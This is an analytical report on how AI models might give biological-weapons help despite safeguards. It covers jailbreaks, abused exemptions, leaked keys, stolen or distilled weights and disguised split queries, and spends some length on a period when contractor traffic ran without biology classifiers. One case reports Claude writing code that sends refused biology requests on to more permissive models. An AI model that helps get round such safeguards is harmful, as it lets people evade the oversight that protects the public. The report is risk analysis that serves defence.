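# Channels for biological misuse of AI beyond jailbreaks, and how expert estimates treat unknown risks

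## The risk, the safeguards and the ways around them

AI-assisted biological misuse is the use of an AI model to help someone make or release a biological weapon. The main concern is large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which can explain much published science to anyone who asks. Developers therefore put safeguards around their strongest models. Public attention goes mostly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give help its developer built it to withhold.

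A channel is any way a person can get an AI model's help with biological harm despite the developer's safeguards. A jailbreak is one of several channels. A pathway is the whole route from the person's intent to the harm, and it includes materials, money and laboratory work as well as the AI's help. An analyst judging the size of the danger has to consider every channel, including those nobody has thought of.

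### Two kinds of dangerous help

Developers fear that a model might help people with modest training to produce an existing weapon, or help experts to produce a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Mythos 5.1 model defines a threshold for each risk, called CB-1 and CB-2 for "chemical and biological". A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team could go from design to deployment without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

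Anthropic introduced the current wording of the CB-2 threshold in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The February edition had described the threat as moderately resourced groups causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi objected that the new version covers only the replacement of scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help.

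The usual measure of whether a model has crossed such a line is uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other resources available. For Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet, and the others had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders at the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold of concern. The uplift from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70 times. Every participant in the Opus 4 test still made critical errors, and the test covered only written plans, not laboratory work. A separate trial has since tested novices in a laboratory.

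Such results are uncertain, so developers tend to act before they are sure. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes CB-1, and treats the model as if it does. It judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. Anthropic wrote that the CB-2 decision for the earlier Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. It released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and judged that this model was also below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had never made clear what score would have changed it.

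OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two similar thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, High means roughly that a model gives novices meaningful help with known threats, while Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, and did the same with GPT-5 a month later, calling both decisions precautionary.

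### The layers of protection

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This behaviour is stored in the model's weights, its learned parameters. Refusal training depends on nobody changing the weights and on harmful requests looking harmful. It is a weak defence by itself. Anthropic says that many widely known jailbreaks get around the refusals of most current models, and that these jailbreaks are universal, meaning they work across most questions in a domain.

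Universality matters because developers assume that an attacker will need repeated help. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model less capable, is of little use. The company admits that it could be wrong, because someone might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards against that kind of attack.

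A classifier guard is a separate AI system that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous content. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company built its first ones. Staff sorted uses into prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, generated artificial examples of each, and trained language models on these to tell the three apart. The guards have since become much broader. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for Mythos. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's guards block most biology research tasks, and an older model, Opus 5, answers instead. In early testing, the new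 version produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than its predecessor, and Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before.

A classifier guard can only block traffic that passes through it, so the developer has to run it on every route to the model, including other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic checks this by sending the same batches of test prompts through its own service, Amazon's and Google's to see whether each blocks the same content.

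The next safeguard is account checks, in which the developer enforces a usage policy, investigates suspicious customers and shuts them out. This layer relies on users having accounts that can be traced to a person and conversations that the developer can examine. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biological misuse is one of its seven areas of harm. The users whom Anthropic blocked included scientists whose work with Claude could have supported weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Only one case of misuse in the threat report, the illicit copying of a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. However, Anthropic had said in February that it was putting less weight on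 after-the-fact monitoring for jailbreaks because the results were not actionable enough.

Classifier guards that block most biology also block biologists, so developers grant exemptions that let vetted users work with a model without those guards. When Anthropic set up its system in 2025, it considered whether an organisation was legitimate, had basic security and had kept to the rules in the past. Since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who can show a need, rather than to the whole organisation. By February 2026 one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. A government version of Claude on classified networks, open to users with the right clearance, needed no classifier guards. The exemption system depends on vetted users being honest and keeping their passwords safe. Many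 exempt users reach the model through an API, an interface that lets programs use a model hosted on the developer's servers, and anyone who holds the API key looks like the customer.

The last layer is the security of the model's weights, since a thief who copies them can run the model anywhere. Anthropic believes that most attackers would find the weights difficult to steal, but explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim. The company has continued to strengthen this layer. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes new, highly restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and a delay of at least six weeks to the next training run while the company improves its defences. These measures are relevant only when a developer wants to keep its weights private, and some developers publish theirs.

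A jailbreak works through the conversation, where it has to defeat refusal training and, if one is running, the classifier guard. It doesn't affect the vetting of exempt users or the security protecting the weights, and it leaves a trail in the jailbreaker's account. But the layers don't add up to as much protection as one might hope, because an attacker can go around a layer without defeating it. Someone with stolen weights can run the model without the classifier guard or an account. Refusal training remains in the stolen model, but they can remove it by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. A test showing that a model is nearly impossible to jailbreak is therefore good evidence about jailbreaks, but not about other routes to misuse.

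### The channels

The main channels, in general terms, are these.

- With a jailbreak, a person uses an ordinary account and prompts the model in a way that gets past its refusals and its guard.
- With an abused exemption, a vetted user, or someone who has deceived the vetters, turns unguarded access to harm.
- An access path without guards is a route on which the developer does not run the classifiers, as in the case that Constantin reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).
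- With a leaked key, an outsider gets hold of an exempt customer's API key and works under that customer's name.
- With stolen weights, a thief, or someone whom the thief supplies, runs a private copy of the model.
- An altered open-weight model starts as one that anyone can download, run and change, and a person then fine-tunes it so that it refuses less or knows more.
- A specialised biological model works on data such as protein or genetic sequences, and may have no habit of refusing because it does not hold conversations.
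- With innocent-looking questions, a person splits or disguises a dangerous task as ordinary research, a tactic that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* attributes to sophisticated actors.
- "Other" is everything that nobody has named.

The division is partly a matter of taste. Anthropic published its own list of eight variants in February 2026. It counts a stolen key as one form of abused exemption but splits jailbreaks into three types, according to who finds them and who else knows about them. A list with many lines for jailbreaks and one for everything else can mislead readers about where the risk lies, even if each line is accurate.

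### Why analysts ask experts

The record of past attacks is too short to give a precise estimate of the risk of a biological catastrophe. Anthropic notes that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons, but rarely and with limited casualties. Suppose fifty years had passed without a catastrophic biological attack. If the risk were constant at nearly 6% a year, a run that long would still occur about one time in twenty, so the record could not exclude that risk at the usual 95% confidence level. It also could not exclude a risk a thousand times smaller. Nearly all of those years would also predate AI that could coach a novice.

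Recent misuse cases do not fill the gap, because they include only what a developer noticed on its own service and leave out people who run altered models at home.

Capability tests help somewhat more, but they measure only the model, and the risk also depends on the people who would use it. Anthropic gives three reasons for caution about its own results. First, it does not know how skilled the likely attackers are. Second, specialists disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that turns theory into a working procedure. If it matters a great deal, even an excellent written answer will leave a novice stuck. Third, testers have to use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. From all this, Anthropic concluded in February that its models' contribution to CB-1 risk was "very low but not negligible". It was referring primarily to marginal risk, the risk that one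 model or developer adds to what would exist without it, but believed the same would hold for the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. In the September system card, Anthropic described the risk as "low" rather than "very low".

Words like these are hard to compare or check, so some analysts use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting probability judgements from specialists when data are lacking. Analysts can phrase the question in two ways.

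An outcome-level estimate is a probability given directly for the harm, whatever its cause. For instance, an analyst might ask how likely it is that a biological attack will kill more than some number of people before a given year. Forecasters answered questions of roughly this kind in 2025 and 2026. In principle the answer covers every channel, known or unknown, but an expert may consider only two or three vivid routes and report the result as the total. The analyst cannot tell from the number whether this happened, and so cannot simply add a margin for unknown causes, because the expert may already have included one.

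A pathway model breaks the problem up. It is a calculation that multiplies and adds estimates for the steps of named pathways. In a bare version, each channel *i* gets an expected number of attempts a year, *a*, a probability that an attempt yields useful help, *g*, and a probability that the help ends in catastrophe, *s*. The expected number of catastrophes a year from the listed channels is then

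R(listed) = a₁g₁s₁ + a₂g₂s₂ + … + aₙgₙsₙ

and, as long as the result is small, it is close to the yearly probability. The gain is that people can argue about one step at a time. A biologist who doubts *s* need not have any opinion about leaked keys.

Leaving a channel off the list amounts to assuming that its risk is zero. The resulting uncertainty about the total is called completeness uncertainty. If unlisted channels account for a share *u* of the true risk, and the estimates for the listed channels are right, the true risk is R(listed) divided by 1 − *u*. To take invented numbers, if a model estimates the risk at 0.8% a year, the true risk is 1.0% if *u* is a fifth and 1.6% if *u* is a half.

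The error can also run in the other direction. The estimates for the listed channels may be too high, and the sum already includes some attackers who would take an unlisted route, because the modeller assumed that they would try a jailbreak. An analyst can also add an "other" category for everything not named. This makes the gap visible, but somebody still has to choose a number for it.

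## Anthropic's list of eight channels, February 2026

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 lists eight "threat variants", which are ways someone might get lasting help with a known chemical or biological weapon from one of its models. The list covers individuals or small groups with modest resources. Anthropic applies it only to models that run behind classifier guards, because it believes its weaker models could give little help even to an attacker with full access to them.

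Seven of the eight variants come from an earlier list in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's name for the set of protections that includes the guards. Anthropic wrote the report to show that it had met a standard in its own safety policy. It interpreted the standard as requiring it to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in their way, but granted that a stricter reader might ask for protection against every path. The list was part of Anthropic's case that the safeguards were sufficient, not a calculation of the total risk, which it said "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

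Anthropic's judgements changed slightly between the two reports.

| Channel | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Rarely available, at most one day in five to ten | Rare, with no known case in six months or more |
| A universal jailbreak that the attacker finds | Unlikely | Plausible, but few exist and most weaken the model |
| A universal jailbreak that the attacker gets from someone else | Unlikely | Unlikely |
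| An abused exemption | Unlikely | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Weights stolen for private use | Very challenging for the vast majority of attackers | Very challenging for the majority of attackers |
| Stolen weights that then circulate | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A redacted item | Not on the list | Hidden from readers |
| Uplift without any of the above | Unlikely, because the guards block such attempts | Unlikely, because the guards limit such attempts |

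The February wording is weaker in four rows: the self-found jailbreak, the exemption, the private theft and the last item. The changes are small and some may be only editorial, but they are all in the same direction.

### Jailbreaks and the need for repeated help

Anthropic regards the public jailbreak as the most likely channel, and says it would be very significant without the guards. By February the company was paying up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 people a month were looking for them. They found some, and Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped. It argues that an attacker working alone would struggle to do better than all these testers. An attacker who wanted to buy a jailbreak would need a seller who had kept it secret from the company, and would risk detection while buying it.

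This is fairly good evidence about jailbreaks, since so many people had a financial reason to look for them. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks traded privately. Anthropic's contractors had found none for sale, but the company admits that they may have failed to get into the places where jailbreaks are sold.

The 2025 forecast that a good public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten is reassuring only if the attacker needs a lot of help. Someone who needs answers on thirty particular days, spread over several months, would get them on three to six of those days. Someone who needs a single long session can wait for a day when one is available. If each day's chance were independent, that wait would average five to ten days.

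The whole list depends on Anthropic's assumption that attackers need repeated help over a long period. In 2025 Anthropic had "provisionally excluded" shorter interactions from its main analysis. If brief help is enough, the company still expects its safeguards to reduce the risk, because they are also meant to block brief requests and because jailbreaks tend to make answers worse, but it is less confident of this.

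The evidence on this assumption is mixed. Participants' gains in Anthropic's two-day planning trial suggest that a model can give a lot of planning help quickly. But all of their plans had critical errors, and someone carrying out a flawed plan would probably have to come back to the model with questions, which supports Anthropic's view.

Newer models also do more with each request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full text of the September threat intelligence report, describes a user who had Opus 5 draft a research proposal, from the central hypothesis to the contingency plans, in about an hour. The proposal was for a specialised laboratory, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do, but it suggests that the number of queries or days is becoming a poor measure of how much help a user has received.

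The assumption also has a consequence that Anthropic does not spell out. If attackers need months of help, they should want access that lasts for months, so a jailbreak that the company might fix next week is less useful to them than an exempt account or a private copy of the model. Greater confidence in the assumption is therefore a reason to pay more attention to those other channels.

### Exemptions

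An attacker could abuse an exemption by passing the vetting or by stealing the API key of someone who had. One life-sciences company has up to 10,000 exemptions, compared with a few hundred elsewhere, but Anthropic does not say how many of the 10,000 employees were using. The government version of Claude could reach far more people. Anthropic says it will serve as many authorised users as it has capacity for, and notes that millions of people hold US Secret or Top Secret clearances.

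Anthropic gives several reasons for calling abuse unlikely. Its staff vet applicants by hand, and since November 2025 they have also considered whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. After granting access, Anthropic monitors exempt customers, requires them to meet security standards, and pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked keys. It has redacted some details of the vetting, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how hard the process would be to cheat.

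Some of these reasons do not apply to government users. In an appendix on its range of models, Anthropic says that it does not currently monitor how they use Claude, and that it has trained their version to refuse fewer requests relevant to national security. For these users, protection depends on the government's clearance process and the isolated networks where the model runs. These are serious barriers to outsiders but do much less to stop a cleared person with bad intentions.

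The numbers matter because a small risk per person can add up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10,000 people hold exemptions and that each has a one in 10,000 chance in a given year of turning to harm or losing a key to someone who would. The chance of at least one such event in the year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If the chance per person is one in a million, the total is about 1%. Anthropic has not published an estimate of the chance per person and may have no good way to make one. It expects to grant more exemptions over time and says it will have to keep improving the vetting as it does.

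In one criminal case in the September report, Anthropic found that attackers had stolen AI keys from their victims' software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Nothing in that account suggests that the key belonged to a customer with a biology exemption, or that the thieves were interested in biology. But three weeks is long enough to count as the sustained access that Anthropic believes a weapon-maker would need.

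The danger may also be smaller than the numbers imply, because most exempt users at a life-sciences company presumably have scientific training and would gain less from the model's help with known weapons than the novices Anthropic is worried about here. Those novices would have to get access through deception or theft.

### Stolen weights

Two items on the list begin with the theft of a model's weights. In one, the thief runs the model privately. In the other, the thief makes a version without safeguards widely available, and someone else uses it for harm.

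Anthropic describes ten controls against theft of its model weights. It limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so copying several terabytes of weights would take longer and be easier to spot. A second employee must approve any request for access to the weights, and staff devices run only approved software. The company believes these measures would defeat most criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies.

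Anthropic's claim excludes three kinds of attacker. The first two are state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and around ten other groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop new methods of attack. The third is "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines by access rather than by skill, as insiders who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights or who can request it for a limited time. The exclusion therefore covers the employees who are best placed to steal a model. The rule requiring a second employee's approval should make theft harder for any one of them, but Anthropic does not claim that it is enough.

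The exclusions hardly affect the case of private use, because an individual with modest resources is not a state and probably does not work on Anthropic's servers.

They matter much more when stolen weights circulate, because the thief and the eventual attacker are then different people. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model for its own use and later lose control of it, or an employee might publish one out of conviction. Anthropic calls this channel unlikely because theft is difficult and because the thief would have to make the model generally available without the company finding out and shutting it down. The first reason offers no reassurance about the thieves Anthropic has excluded. As for the second, shutting a model down is feasible if someone runs it as a public website, but much harder once people have copied the files to their own machines. The company redacted part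 of a footnote to this passage, so it may have a stronger argument than the one it published.

Stolen weights would be hard for many lone attackers to use, because a model of several terabytes needs expensive hardware. Few of them own it, although some could rent it. However, stolen weights might be more useful to an attacker than access to the hosted model. Anthropic left some material out of its training data to make its models less dangerous, and concedes that a sophisticated thief could plausibly reverse the effect by fine-tuning.

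The exception for states has become more important since February, when Anthropic judged that its best model, Opus 4.6, could not give well-resourced teams substantial help with novel weapons, so a state had less to gain by stealing it for that purpose. Anthropic no longer says this of Mythos 5, but thezvi noted in his review of the August report that the weights were still protected at the ASL-3 level.

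### The redacted item

The February list includes a seventh variant but redacts all details about it. Anthropic describes all the variants after the public jailbreak as less likely than that one, so it presumably considers the seventh less likely too. It probably redacted the details for public safety, the reason it gives for several other redactions in the report, since describing a route it cannot yet close would help the people it is trying to stop.

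Secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the reasoning. A developer can address this by showing the hidden material to a reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic did this for the same report's section on automated research, giving non-public material to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026). METR did not review the biological section.

The hidden item cannot be the gap in safeguards that Anthropic found on platforms used by its contractors, because Anthropic later wrote that its February report had not considered those platforms.

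### Innocent-looking questions

The last variant is uplift that an attacker gets "despite not doing any of the above". Anthropic's example is a person who asks about seemingly harmless topics and uses the answers in dangerous work. The company thinks this is unlikely because it designed its safeguards to limit such tactics, and it says they block a quite broad range of biology.

This view is plausible for novices. Splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions requires knowing what the parts are and how to put the answers together, so the tactic suits people who already have training, and they need less help to begin with.

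Such people do use it, at least in other fields. Anthropic's September report describes a group that was developing software for guided rockets. Its members hid the software's purpose and split their work across sessions so that no single session showed the whole plan. The safeguards blocked many of their requests but let others through. The group tested a rocket, apparently without success.

The problem is worse in biology, because the same experiment may serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme, and the conversation a guard reads often contains nothing that would distinguish the two. In February Anthropic was confident that the guards would handle the last variant. By September it had accepted their limits, writing that in highly technical areas of this kind a classifier cannot both permit the beneficial work and prevent the harm, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological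 abilities is through programmes for trusted users. This moves some of the risk elsewhere on the list, because a trusted user has an exemption or something like it, and safety would depend more on vetting.

Anthropic had meanwhile retrained the biology guard on Fable 5 to block far fewer harmless questions. The company checked that the new guard still generally responded to harmful and dual-use research, and consulted outside experts about where to draw the line. The change helps ordinary biologists, but it also gives a skilled person more room to ask for pieces of a dangerous project.

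### The biological cases of September 2026

In the September report's five biological cases, scientists or the services they used got around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries by using resellers, anonymous accounts and rented servers in the United States. Anthropic does not describe a stolen model or an abused biology exemption in any of the five.

The first case began when a safeguard blocked a grant application from a military research institute, which planned research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developer had built a system that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for redirecting biology questions to more permissive models, after the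 developer described the redirection as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit papers from the same research, in which the scientists emphasised the functions their altered viruses had lost.

Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Safeguards on the stronger models limited this person to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest models Anthropic offered. Anthropic believes the help was mostly clerical and far less than a better model would have given. This case is the best evidence in the report that the safeguards reduce uplift, and it is also an example of a person responding to a safeguard by moving to a model without one.

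The guards did little in the remaining three cases. One was the research proposal that Opus 5 drafted in an hour for a customer of a reseller with more than a dozen clients. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the guard did not block it, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two users were designing or redesigning toxins, largely with medical aims, as part of state-supported research. One of them told Claude to keep the toxin descriptions vague in progress reports. Anthropic says its guard largely allowed this work because the company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons.

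The cases show that trained scientists in institutions could get substantial help through accounts that needed no jailbreak. Anthropic had left that possibility open in February, when it wrote that it had not yet extended its safeguards to all the uses that might contribute to novel weapons. It does not assert that any of these scientists intended harm or take the cases as a sign that an attack is close. The cases also do not test most of the February list, which is about individuals and small groups with little expertise.

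The five cases are a poor guide to how common such use is. Anthropic chose them as the most notable from a larger number and says they are not typical. They also exclude any such use outside Anthropic's own service. Anthropic could not see the content of some traffic because it came through arrangements under which the company retains no data.

The investigators' search methods also affected what they found. Several of the accounts stood out because they used false locations or had links to accounts that Anthropic had already banned. A scientist asking the same questions from a permitted country, under a real name, would probably have attracted less notice. Anthropic also ran a separate thirty-day search of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such a search provides no evidence about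 lone individuals or institutions in friendly countries.

Some of these biases could lead to an overestimate. Anthropic treated some work as concerning partly because of the institution behind it, and some of these projects may be just what the scientists said they were. Nobody can estimate a rate of misuse from five cases without knowing what fraction of misuse the company detects and what fraction of its detections are really misuse.

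Journalists gave different impressions of how far the users got. WDBO (2026), a radio station in Florida, described unnamed actors "attempting" to use the models for research that could have led to biological weapons. CBS News described Anthropic as disrupting the scientists. Both descriptions fit the first request in the first case, which the guard blocked. They fit the rest less well, because most of the users received help before Anthropic banned them, and the platform in the first case continued to operate afterwards. A reader who saw only the phrase "biological weapons" might think Anthropic had caught people building them, which the company does not claim.

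### Likelihoods in words

The only figure Anthropic gives for any item on its February list is the forecast about public jailbreaks, which estimates how often a jailbreak would be available, not how often anyone would use it to do harm. Its other judgements are in words such as "unlikely" and "plausible", and it does not say whether "unlikely" means unlikely for a particular attacker or unlikely to happen at all within a year. These can be very different, as the arithmetic on exemptions shows.

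It also does not explain how the separate judgements combine. Suppose "unlikely" means that a determined attacker has a 5% chance of getting help through a given channel, and that the seven channels other than the public jailbreak are independent. The chance that at least one works is then 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. With 1% for each channel, it is about 7%. The 5% and 1% are invented, and real channels are not independent, since someone who can deceive Anthropic's vetters may also be good at disguising questions. But a reader could reasonably take "unlikely" to mean either 5% or 1%, and the results would justify quite different levels of concern.

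The same difficulty affects the overall verdict of "very low but not negligible". After discovering the contractor gap, Anthropic revised its assessment of the February risk to "low". thezvi pointed out that the company has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium", which leaves the choice among them partly to feeling. The August report has a separate list of eight pathways, which concerns AI models acting against their developers' wishes. He objected that showing those eight to be unlikely does not rule out dangers missing from the list. This objection also applies to a list of ways to misuse a model for biology.

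Taken literally, Anthropic's last variant, uplift "despite not doing any of the above", is a catch-all category that includes every remaining way of getting help. People tend to give too little weight to such categories. Anthropic's reason for calling this variant unlikely covers only innocent-looking questions. If help comes by some other unlisted route, the guards' skill at spotting disguised questions may be irrelevant.

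One such route is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it acquires similar abilities. Anthropic says it has detected unauthorised distillation by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. According to the company's own research, distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contain little biology, and Claude's safeguards do not carry over. A person could then get some of Claude's abilities from another company's model without an Anthropic account. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and so has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, which makes independent confirmation of the finding useful. None of the seven visible items mentions distillation. The redacted item might, but it would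 be an odd thing to hide because Anthropic made a public disclosure about distillation in the same month as the list.

Another channel is a failure of the safeguards themselves. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that a period with the safeguards down would be somewhat worse than one with a public universal jailbreak, and that it expected such failures to be rare. When it published that footnote, the safeguards had already been off for months on the contractor platforms that Constantin later wrote about.

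## Contractor access without biological filters, 2025 to 2026

The contractors worked on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people talk with its models and rate their answers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in its second *Risk Report* that the classifiers that guard against biological misuse had not run on any traffic through these platforms until April 2026. The company had released its first models with such classifiers in May 2025, so the gap lasted eleven months. Constantin reports that roughly 50,000 people had access in that time and produced around 133 million exchanges.

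That is about 2,700 exchanges each. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only rating a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that many of these vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the people with modest training whom the safeguards are meant to stop. It conceded in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Developers pay red-teamers to try to get harmful answers out of a model, so someone in that job could ask for dangerous help without arousing suspicion.

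Like exempt users, the contractors had access without the biological filters, but they had not gone through the manual vetting that Anthropic requires for an exemption. They also greatly outnumbered the users at the life-sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions. Using the invented rates applied earlier to exemptions, the chance that at least one of 50,000 people would use the access for harm is about 5% if each person has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, and over 99% if each has a one-in-10,000 chance. The lower rate seems more plausible because Anthropic itself did not know the filters were off, so hardly anyone could have taken the work to exploit their absence. The models presumably also still had their refusal training, although that is weak by itself.

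### Why nobody noticed

A single flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging. Traffic that the classifiers would have caught "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The usual records would therefore have contained no alerts from the contractors, whether or not any of them had asked anything dangerous.

Users did not report the missing filters either. Anthropic hears complaints when a filter blocks too much, but a missing filter prompts none because the model simply answers.

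The absence of alerts could still have revealed that the filters were missing. Anthropic's later search of the old conversations flagged 1,197 transcripts, or between three and four a day. A working filter of similar strictness would have produced regular alerts for eleven months, so a complete absence could not have been chance. To notice it, someone would have had to compare the number of alerts from each platform, including the contractors' platforms. Anthropic now writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

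### The search through old conversations

Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual use, but no clearly concerning misuse.

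This is good evidence against open misuse on a large scale. Anthropic searched all the messages, not just a sample, and the number of hits from red-teaming shows that Sonnet 5 could recognise at least some dangerous requests. If dozens of contractors had bluntly asked for help with a weapon, Sonnet 5 would almost certainly have flagged some of those requests.

The search is much weaker evidence about a few careful people. Its value depends on Sonnet 5's sensitivity, which is the share of truly concerning transcripts that it flags, and none of the published accounts gives a figure for this. If the sensitivity is *q* and there were *n* concerning transcripts, the chance that Sonnet 5 missed them all is

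(1 − q)ⁿ

provided that it misses each one independently. With a sensitivity of 90%, a clean result rules out two or more concerning transcripts at the usual 95% confidence level. With 50% it rules out only five or more, and with 10% only 29 or more. The assumption of independence is generous, because a person who disguises one conversation well will probably disguise the others too. The calculation also assumes that staff would recognise a concerning transcript when they read it.

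Anthropic knows which conversations were red-teaming, so it could estimate the sensitivity by calculating what share of the harmful ones Sonnet 5 flagged. That estimate would probably be too high for a real attacker, since a red-teamer has no reason to hide from a later search.

Anthropic had identified a red-teaming job as a likely way for an attacker to gain access, but its staff read only a small part of the red-teamers' transcripts. If the 30 transcripts they read came from the 378 that Sonnet 5 had flagged, they had an 8% chance of reading any particular one. If five of those 378 had been malicious, staff would have had about a one-in-three chance of reading at least one. Even then, they might not have recognised it, because an attacker in that job would type much the same requests as an honest colleague.

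A search of this kind can also miss a pattern that runs across many conversations. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because someone developing a weapon may send only requests that look harmless individually, and investigators may see the danger only when they put many of them together. A contractor's requests could look harmless individually too, and none of the accounts mentions Anthropic linking conversations by the same person.

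Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. It noted that most of the conversations were short, and it believes a novice needs sustained help over weeks. But someone can get a lot of help through many short conversations, and the average contractor had about eight exchanges a day. thezvi doubts that an attacker needs weeks of help. He thinks an attacker may be stuck at only one point, or a few, and that a single interaction could be enough to get past it. If he is right, the short conversations are weak evidence that the risk was low.

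### The contractors' API key

The second incident involved far fewer people but a stronger model. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time. It ran without its biological classifiers when accessed this way.

The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was available on it for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April 2026, contained the incident within 90 minutes, and closed the route the same day. The contractors got no model weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks.

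The 90-minute response was fast, but it is a poor measure of the risk because an attacker benefits from all the time before the developer finds out. In this case that took weeks, and the developer found out only through an outsider. Two weeks with Mythos Preview is at the short end of the period Anthropic thinks a novice would need. Anthropic's searches for leaked keys on criminal markets would not have found this one if the contractors kept it to themselves.

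Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk from this incident low. thezvi agrees that nobody is likely to have used the key for biological weapons. He would worry far more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on the answers. Anthropic could quickly cancel the key, but it could do nothing about a model already trained this way.

### The change from "very low" to "low"

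In August Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk its models posed for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". Its rating for August is "low but not negligible", as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) also reports.

Anthropic raised its risk rating even though the gap probably did no harm. It explained that the discovery implies "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The February rating relied on the guards running wherever people Anthropic had not vetted could use its strongest models. Anthropic had not known that the guards were missing in some of those places. The higher rating is partly an allowance for failures it has yet to find. How large that allowance should be depends on how many such gaps Anthropic had expected before it found this one, which readers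 cannot infer from a change in a verbal rating.

thezvi thinks that Anthropic is worrying about the right thing. If someone told him that they had got around the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had literally gone around them and had not needed a jailbreak.

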